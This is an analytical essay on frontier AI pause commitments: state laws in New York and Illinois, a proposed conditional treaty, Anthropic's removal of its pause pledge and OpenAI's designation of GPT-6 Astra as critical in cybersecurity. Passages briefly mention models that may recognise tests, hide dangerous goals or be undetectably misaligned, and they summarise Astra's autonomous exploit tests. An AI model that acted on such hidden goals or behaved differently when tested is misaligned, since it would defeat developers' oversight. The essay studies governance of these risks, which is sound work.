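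This was a conditional pause in law, though a limited one because it did not restrict training. But the Act counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and testing, so a company could not have avoided the rule by keeping a dangerous model for its staff. Nor could it have changed the standard by editing its own policy. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a developer that broke the rule, and for a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation or up to $30 million for later ones.

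New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 but negotiated amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also removed the prohibition and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

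The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, still contains one ban on development. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with its owners and contact details and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The amended Act has no equivalent ban on developing a model that is too dangerous.

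New York kept some rules stricter than California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A new office in the state's financial regulator may consider further reporting requirements.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois became the third state to pass such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the first to require independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are due to begin in 2028. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. The final Act dropped the requirement.

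The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has rules to keep auditors independent. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The developer must let auditors see unredacted versions of the published documents. Auditors report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material departures, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

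The audit addresses the old complaint that nobody outside a company could check whether it kept its word. An auditor could find that a developer had crossed one of its own thresholds and failed to apply the safeguards it promised. But the auditor checks compliance with the Act, which lets the developer choose its thresholds. A developer with weak commitments could pass every year, and the audits would do more harm than good if the public took a pass to mean that the models were safe.

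### Did company policies set a floor or a ceiling?

Karnofsky said in February 2026 that having a policy like an RSP had become a substantial part of the most promising regulation that had passed or come close to passing. But he did not think governments had come close to requiring either specific, ambitious safeguards or pauses under stated conditions.

The state laws support his view, and nothing Illinois has done since changes that on pauses. He was a little too pessimistic if we count the EU code, under which developers are asked to make risks acceptable, not just describe what they do. Still, no regulator has specified a capability at which every developer must stop.

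He concluded that, at least in the present political climate, regulation can much more easily require something developers already do than something nobody does yet, because policymakers care enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down. He therefore hoped less that RSPs would lead companies to agree that a strict regime would be desirable in principle, and more that companies would adopt measures that do not slow them down, which governments could later make compulsory.

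Writing companies' existing practices into law is a sensible way to require better testing, reporting and security, but a poor way to get a pause, which by definition slows a developer down. If legislators require only what companies already practise, they will not require pauses until companies have shown that they can pause and survive. In 2023 Karnofsky hoped for the opposite order, in which companies would accept the principle of pausing and governments would then enforce it on everyone.

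Campos predicted that companies would get a weak version of the framework into law, in which case the law would require no more than their own policies did. The American record fits his prediction well. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. Legislators then dropped the audits from SB 53, and New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky deployment. Each time, the rule that survived was closer to what leading companies were already doing. California and Illinois also barred cities from adding their own rules in this area.

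Illinois is the main American evidence that early rules don't set a fixed limit on later ones. Nine months after California passed its law without requiring audits, Illinois copied most of that law and added an audit requirement. A commenter who defended RSPs against Campos in 2023 had expected early rules to make stricter ones easier to pass, and that seems to have happened here. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states now share a core template, so a fourth legislature could add a required pause without having to write the rest from scratch, though no state has required one yet.

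The texts of the laws are good evidence that lawmakers borrowed the form of company policies such as RSPs. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that major developers had already established such frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice", and New York's legislature repeated the finding almost word for word.

It is much harder to tell whether RSPs made the laws weaker. Legislators in both states voted for stricter bills when company policies already existed, so the policies had not satisfied them. The governors wanted weaker rules. RSPs may have given the governors a milder alternative to support. Or the governors may have objected to strict rules for unrelated reasons, in which case there might have been no law at all without RSPs to copy. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's governor convened a working group to find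 another approach after the veto, and the result was SB 53. That sequence is compatible with either explanation.

### A treaty with a condition

State laws also cannot bind a developer in China, and fear of foreign rivals is one of the main arguments for an escape clause. In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty to deal with this. Signatories would include at least the United States and China, and each would halt any potentially unsafe training within its borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. The group expected that, after signing, the most powerful countries would want to verify one another's compliance and stop anyone else from building uncontrollable AI.

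The proposed treaty drew on a policy paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that recommended if-then commitments triggered by dangerous capabilities. It was meant to be more acceptable than the immediate global pause that PauseAI wanted. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had compared worrying about extinction from AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Someone who agreed with him could still sign, because the treaty would not affect existing models or systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling.

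The national AI safety institutes would decide how close was too close. One reader objected that the group had announced a solution but left its crucial detail for somebody else to work out later. The objection is fair, though it applies to most if-then commitments. As public bodies, the institutes have less reason than a company to overlook a warning, but their governments may badly want to stay ahead. The American and Chinese institutes would also have to interpret the same evidence the same way. Anthropic could not reach a confident conclusion about a single weapons threshold even after months of testing its own model.

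The treaty would also let developers continue with more general models if they could show a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit. The group suggested 0.002% a year, or one chance in 50,000, which it described as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. No one knows how to show that the risk is that low, as with the proof of safety in *Taking control*, so once triggered the treaty would work much like an indefinite pause on general AI. Governments that signed because the trigger seemed remote might not have realized they were agreeing to such a pause.

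The group argued that countries should agree on the rules early because a breakthrough might lead to human-level AI within a few months of training. But a breakthrough that sudden could also push a model past the danger point between two tests, before any institute had declared the condition met. The treaty would need a wide safety margin to prevent this.

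## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its RSP, which no longer commits the company to stop training or hold back a model whenever its safeguards are not ready in time. That commitment had made Anthropic's policy stand out. California's law, in force for less than eight weeks, did not prevent the change because it lets developers rewrite their frameworks and Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the drafting.

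### What the old and new policies promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic had described its RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment applied whatever other developers did. Anthropic gave up this approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) because the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

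| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Company plans that do not depend on competitors, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic will not promise to follow alone |
| Security measures are late | Stop training (version 1.0) | No duty to stop, except in the cases listed in an appendix |
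| Deployment measures are late | Delay the release (version 1.0) | No duty to delay, with the same exceptions |
| Safeguards for future models | Numbered levels, with ASL-4 and above largely undefined | A "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, as an industry recommendation |
| Planning | Safeguards had to be ready when a model reached the threshold | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
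| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards (from version 2.0) | A Risk Report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |
| Outside review | Expert input into the company's assessments (from version 2.0) | Full public review, required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions |

For models that could help amateurs make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for the industry. The company will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it expects to meet the standard it recommends to everyone.

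Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans are much further apart for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that a developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the model itself has dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, record and analyse all its critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, improve its red-teaming and publish the findings. Carrying out this plan would not guarantee that Anthropic could make the argument it recommends.

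The Risk Reports are supposed to expose such gaps. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision. If Anthropic thinks the industry's systems pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must also compare itself with those competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

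These duties include much of the disclosure in METR's 2023 escape clause, but METR meant the clause as an exception to a general rule of pausing, and Anthropic has dropped that rule.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix on competitors contains the remaining commitments to delay. They cover two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
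- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** There is strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument for their own. Anthropic will then delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the appendix also commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to a delay.

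This list omits the most likely situation, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, and one careless competitor is enough to release it from its commitment to match the careful ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, if Anthropic had four relevant competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of making a convincing argument for safety, the chance that all four would do so would be only about 41%.

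Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely under the appendix, whereas in May 2025 it required Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards, because the company could not rule out that its model was dangerous. Anthropic now has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, and it warns that it will often lack the information to judge this. Both delays also require a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines by its ability to speed up research. A model that could help a skilled team design a new biological weapon would not trigger either delay if it could not speed up research enough to meet that definition.

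Anthropic then revised the policy four times in less than five months, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated research; states that Anthropic may pause even if the appendix does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and gives it a veto over the choice of reviewers |
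| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for new weapons: a model that can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the threshold for automated research again; requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction; guarantees the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

The statement on pausing in version 3.1 responded to readers who had found the original unclear. Anthropic said it had always been free to pause, so the change did not alter the substance. By version 3.4, the appendix also included a promise to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Outsiders can learn something about the company's intentions from this promise, but it includes no condition they could check.

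The changes to the research threshold matter more, because the commitments to delay depend on it. In version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.4, the threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic gives the example that if the industry's effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth.

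The July revision excludes a case that some people would have counted as meeting the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI, and AI keeps it at that former rate, then AI has doubled the speed of progress, but the threshold is not met because the overall rate has not risen. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, and that a steady rate is not good evidence of that. This is sensible, but the company was again redefining a condition as its models approached it.

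### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had already concluded that Anthropic could not build the safeguards expected at ASL-4 in time without pausing or restricting its models almost as severely. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that the highest level of security, meant to stop the best-equipped intelligence services, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky wrote that preparing for these levels lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3. Staff could gamble on projects that would probably waste a great deal of effort, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

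This is not enough to justify removing the commitment, because a developer promises to pause for when safeguards are missing. The case for removal also requires that pausing unilaterally would do little good or would do harm.

Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic paused, some companies not far behind would see an opportunity, and would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He did not believe that AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. He also thought that a company leading the race is more credible when it proposes a general slowdown than one that is losing. Competitors have less to fear from a company that has already dropped out, and it has less to offer them in return for slowing down.

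Karnofsky doubted that pausing to raise the alarm would have worked in the political climate of early 2026, since Anthropic was in a grey zone and could not have shown others that the danger was high. He expected that the company would have looked deluded and alarmist. He also doubted that invoking the escape clause, instead of rewriting the policy, would have caused the public alarm that critics imagined. He expected that nobody would have been concerned or done anything, and that other developers would have learned that a company can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

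Karnofsky also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it could have been forced to pause, with little visible benefit to the public. He said he had felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he expected its reports to be more honest once a worrying conclusion could no longer force a pause.

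Campos and others had complained since 2023 that companies were judging their own models. Karnofsky's account from inside Anthropic supports their complaint, though he draws a different conclusion. He reduces the pressure on the company's judgement by making the consequences of an unwelcome finding less severe. The critics would rather keep those consequences and have someone outside the company make the judgement.

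He hoped that the Roadmap would keep the useful part of the old policy, which was the pressure it put on the company to get safety work done. He now thought that such goals work best if they are ambitious but achievable, and that embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews could replace the threat of a pause. There is some early support for this. By April 2026, Anthropic had started its planned security research and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it also built an automated system to find jailbreaks. The company had to show that the system was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. It finished on 6 October 2026, ahead of its own deadline of 1 January 2027.

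But Anthropic chose these goals because it thought it could reach them, and it also decides whether it has. Most of them would be much easier to complete than protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service. The record suggests that the Roadmap can help Anthropic complete difficult engineering work, but it is weaker evidence about whether the company would do work that made it fall behind its competitors.

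### Was a voluntary pause ever the goal?

Karnofsky wrote in his defence of version 3.0 that achieving a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. He thought a few developers with a large lead might conceivably slow down, but said this had never been a major part of the hope for RSPs. Some readers disputed his statement, which is surprising because in 2023 he had recommended RSPs mainly as a route to conditional pauses.

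Much of the dispute depends on what "pause" means, because his earlier writing dealt with three different things.

- **Agreement that some conditions would justify a pause.** This was central to his argument in 2023. He still wants it, and Anthropic's industry recommendations are partly an attempt to win it, though he now puts more hope in practical measures.
- **Regulation that requires a pause.** He considered regulation necessary in 2023 and still did in 2026. He was sad that there was so little interest in rules strict enough to keep the risks low.
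- **A pause by one company while others continue.** He was sceptical of this from the beginning, as his early comment on slowing only the cautious players and the escape clause in his Carnegie paper show.

The record largely supports Karnofsky if "voluntary pause" means one company stopping alone. It gives less support to the impression his advocacy left, because METR's account of RSPs, which he helped word, and his own Carnegie paper both made delay seem like the norm and use of the escape clause seem rare. Karnofsky later acknowledged that METR's wording reflected overestimates of both what evaluations could prove and how willing policymakers would be to assume that AI was dangerous.

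Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic had always warned in its RSP that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The first version was narrower than this suggests, because its emergency provision dealt with extreme cases such as a reckless rogue state. Anthropic had also pointed out the pause commitment to the British government. Karnofsky agreed that it had been easy to think the company was binding itself to pause alone, and he held Anthropic responsible for that. His aims changed less than the critics suspected, but he abandoned the promise that had persuaded many people that those aims were serious.

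### The charge of a broken promise

The critics' complaint is strongest when made for people who relied on the promise. In 2023, Hubinger had advised pause campaigners to get their conditions written into RSPs. Anyone who followed his advice worked for commitments that a company could later delete. Amodei had used the RSP that same year to present a moratorium as an extreme position. Anthropic therefore benefited politically from its promise while the promise barely constrained it, and withdrew it before it could require a pause.

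Anthropic had made a similar promise in Seoul, and version 3.0 has no such general rule. The Seoul commitments let signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did, so it would be hard to show that the company violated their terms. Critics could more easily argue that a promise with so much room for revision was worth less than the governments had claimed.

Karnofsky replied that he had always seen the first RSP as an early version that Anthropic would improve. He said he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design if he had known that people would treat it as sacred. He wanted readers to judge each change on its merits rather than presume that loosening a commitment is wrong. He added that the revision had taken about a year of hard work, so it was unfair to say the company could change its policy whenever it liked.

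This is a fair defence of changing a test that has turned out to be poor. It is less convincing for a promise to pause, which is meant to hold when the developer would prefer to continue, because a developer can always find merits in continuing. The year of internal work also offers little protection to outsiders, who had no vote and saw the result only when it was finished.

Critics could also point to the timing. Two weeks before publishing version 3.0, Anthropic had said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating entry-level research. That threshold required a written case on misalignment, not a pause, so the company was not avoiding an immediate pause. But its leaders thought models could reach the next thresholds, which might well have required one, within two years. Karnofsky gave this as a reason to hurry, because he thought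 changing the rules at the last possible moment, which might come relatively soon, would send a much worse message.

Waiting would have looked worse, but it would also have left time for safeguards, laws or competitors' attitudes to improve. Karnofsky answered that the old requirements were already distorting the company's work every day. He also thought staff could not follow a Roadmap of achievable goals while a second list of safeguards required them to prepare for something else.

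Other developers might also weaken their commitments. Williams and Freund noted in their analysis for GovAI that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's RSP. Those companies could copy its third version too. This could spread Risk Reports and outside reviews as well as the weaker commitment, so the effect on safety could be good or bad. Karnofsky hoped that others would adopt similar policies. He did not believe that any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy, and thought that little would be lost if companies admitted this. He acknowledged that nothing in the text forces a company to write a good Risk Report, and relied on outsiders to compare the reports and shame companies whose reports were worse.

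It is similarly unclear what governments will conclude. Officials might decide that even the most safety-minded company considers its own recommendations unrealistic, or that companies cannot keep the risks low and need regulation. Karnofsky thought both conclusions were mostly true. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments, but was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be taking the same position on regulation as Amodei, which the reader regarded as shirking responsibility. Anthropic had described government action on safety as a long-term project in an unfavourable political climate. But its own policy choices are part of that climate, and a company that lowers its commitments because governments are slow to act makes it easier for them to delay further.

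That autumn, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's positions on legislation, included version 3.0 in a list of grievances, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list also included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a legal compliance framework with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". On this view, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause while doing more than almost anyone to bring the danger closer.

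Amodei answered by citing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety or on principle, including strict biological filters, a delay to its Mythos model and support for California's law. Mowshowitz agreed that these were large sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them. He thought Anthropic could be the best of the available companies and still not be good enough. The Mythos delay shows that a developer can hold back a model without a rule requiring it, but outsiders cannot plan around such restraint because they do not know in advance what will trigger it or when it will end.

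### A test of the incentives argument

Karnofsky's prediction about honesty can be compared with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report makes its case on misaligned models in eight claims and lists several ways in which it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. It rates harm from undetected, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely" to be prevented. A company trying to prove that it had met a standard would probably have avoided such a modest claim.

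METR then examined the report's section on automated research, using a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Some disagreement about the models' capabilities therefore remained after Anthropic removed its pause commitment.

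The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the increase to AI. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Ajeya Cotra, by then at METR, said that from her reading of the study and the RSP, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

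Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said much the same about its future models in an amended prospectus for its planned public share offering. In the prospectus, dated 10 November and quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a document dated the previous day, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

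Under the old RSP, such an announcement could have required Anthropic to pause until it could keep out state-backed attackers. Version 3.4 requires a delay only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor could contain the risk.

Karnofsky can reasonably count this in his favour, because the company admitted something it would have had strong reasons to deny a year earlier. Other pressures may also explain the admission. METR had just published a finding that would have made a denial awkward, and a company selling shares can face legal liability for misleading investors. If either was the main reason, outside scrutiny made the company more candid and the softer consequences mattered less. The critics can also cite the episode, since the company announced that it had met one of its most serious conditions and had no general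 duty to stop.

Outside scrutiny also has limits. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that it wouldn't help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and how they affected its findings, but readers still have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence. Karnofsky had expected good reviewers to be hard to find, partly because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might become important donors to them.

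### What a law would change

Most of Karnofsky's case is against a company binding itself alone. A law could bind its domestic competitors too, which would greatly weaken the argument that they would exploit a pause. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. A company that stopped alone for four months might fall behind its American competitors. If all American developers stopped for four months and Chinese developers kept their previous pace, the Americans would still be two to eight months ahead.

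However, the safeguards would be no easier to build. A law that required protection against the best intelligence services before anyone trained the next model could stop the whole industry for years. People who fear an endless pause would object, and the companies would have strong reasons to lobby against the law.

A legal requirement could also increase the pressure on risk assessments, because a company would lose even more by finding that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic recommends in its RSP that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Karnofsky compared his preferred regime to drug regulation, in which a company must make its case before it may proceed.

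Amodei moved closer to this position in November 2026, when Anthropic postponed training its next model. He proposed a law that would let regulators block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, if the risks were unacceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, a requirement that version 3.0 had left out.

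A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress is less consistent with his proposal. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely difficult for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some respects, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

Any such law would also have to settle who bears the burden of proof when it is unclear whether a model is safe. Everyone the law covers would have to pause if developers must prove safety, but could continue if a regulator must prove danger. Anthropic's old policy put the burden on the developer, and the company decided that it could not bear that burden when other developers did not.

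## OpenAI's critical cyber threshold and GPT-6 Astra

When Anthropic removed its general promise to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had a rule that required it to halt development under a stated condition. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

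The framework is OpenAI's counterpart to an RSP. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes the first version as structurally similar to METR's outline, though OpenAI used different terms.

### What "critical" required in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, graded models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model received one grade without safeguards and another with them. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its grade with safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that grade was high or below.

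A model met OpenAI's critical cyber threshold if, without human help, it could find flaws in all software projects that their makers did not yet know about and develop working attacks on them (zero-day exploits). It also met the threshold if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The rule still allowed OpenAI to continue work that made the model safer, and to resume making it more capable once safeguards had brought the grade down to high. OpenAI also wanted reliable evidence that a critical model would not start such attacks unless someone explicitly told it to.

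One of the framework's worked examples resembles what happened in 2026. In the example, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will reach the critical threshold in cybersecurity within six months, once its training is finished. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards are in place. An independent audit then confirms that the safeguards work before further development takes the model to that threshold.

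In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework but thought its critical thresholds were too high. He also thought it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit.

### The version in force in 2026

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and was still quoting the cyber threshold from that version in August and September 2026.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
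|---|---|---|
| Critical in cybersecurity | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same new kinds of attack |
| Developing a critical model further | Only if safeguards bring the grade down to high | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level; risk during development must be "sufficiently" minimised |
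| Deploying it | Only if safeguards bring the grade down to medium | Only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Tests during development | Whenever effective compute has more than doubled, among other occasions | At a checkpoint that OpenAI selects, if its forecasts justify one |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and good testers are available |
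| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards under certain conditions |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the rewrite introduced stronger requirements for sufficiently minimising risks. OpenAI had good reason to drop the second grade, which came from rerunning capability tests on the protected model. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests does badly on these tests, but someone who steals the model or a skilled attacker may still be able to use the ability. OpenAI called this method "flawed" and said it would test each safeguard directly.

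The new definition was also easier to meet, since a model no longer had to defeat all software to count as Critical. But the consequences of meeting it came to depend more on OpenAI's own judgement. The halt would end when the company had specified adequate standards. The framework described safeguards in detail only for High, the level below Critical, and OpenAI expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical.

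The clause on rivals is much narrower than the escape clause in Karnofsky's Carnegie paper, which a developer could use if a less careful competitor was merely close to a more capable model. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Even then, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Competitors can also affect decisions without this clause, because OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much this existing risk affected the group's judgment.

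Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, thought the new version was better organised, but argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards did not say how certain OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI described its response in three posts in 2026: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) and *Path to Astra* (1 September).

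| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical; paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements | Extra safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or OpenAI forecasts that it will |
| 18 August | Reported that some training and testing of Astra continued, many other jobs were still paused and its largest planned training run of one type was on hold | A halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified standards for that level |
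| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release | A recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by OpenAI's leadership |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment |

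On 1 September, OpenAI would not tell reporters when Astra would be widely available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI published the full evidence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of release. Outsiders had known for almost four weeks that Astra might meet the critical cyber threshold, but they could not examine the detailed case for its safeguards before customers began using it.

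### Was the threshold detected in time?

OpenAI's best evidence came from tests on real software. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. In a separate test, Astra took at most 12 hours to turn an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system into one with full control.

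Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, but this is weaker evidence because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used another that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

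Results from Irregular, an outside security company, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation when it designated Astra as Critical. To avoid the designation, it could have relied on Irregular's findings, argued that one browser and one operating system were not "many" critical systems, or noted that the 2023 framework classed the ability to find high-value exploits against hardened targets as High, not Critical. Because OpenAI could still release Astra after designating it as Critical, the decision fits Karnofsky's argument that companies assess their models more honestly when an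 unwelcome result will not force a long pause.

The warning came before release but late in development. According to the post of 7 August, OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. By then, staff were already using the model. In the 2023 example, by contrast, the company had six months' notice and stopped before the model became critical.

OpenAI had seen cyber abilities growing quickly. It had said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was preparing as though each new model could reach High, and it first treated a deployed model as High in February 2026. The post's description of High included models that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. Under OpenAI's written definitions, such a model needed only to do this across many critical systems, without human help, to be Critical. Because the two levels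 were so close, OpenAI should have treated reaching High as a reason to write the standards for Critical.

### Did work stop?

Some work on Astra was paused, which makes Astra a better test of compliance than Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025, when the safeguards were ready at launch and nothing had to wait. OpenAI said its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still paused on 18 August.

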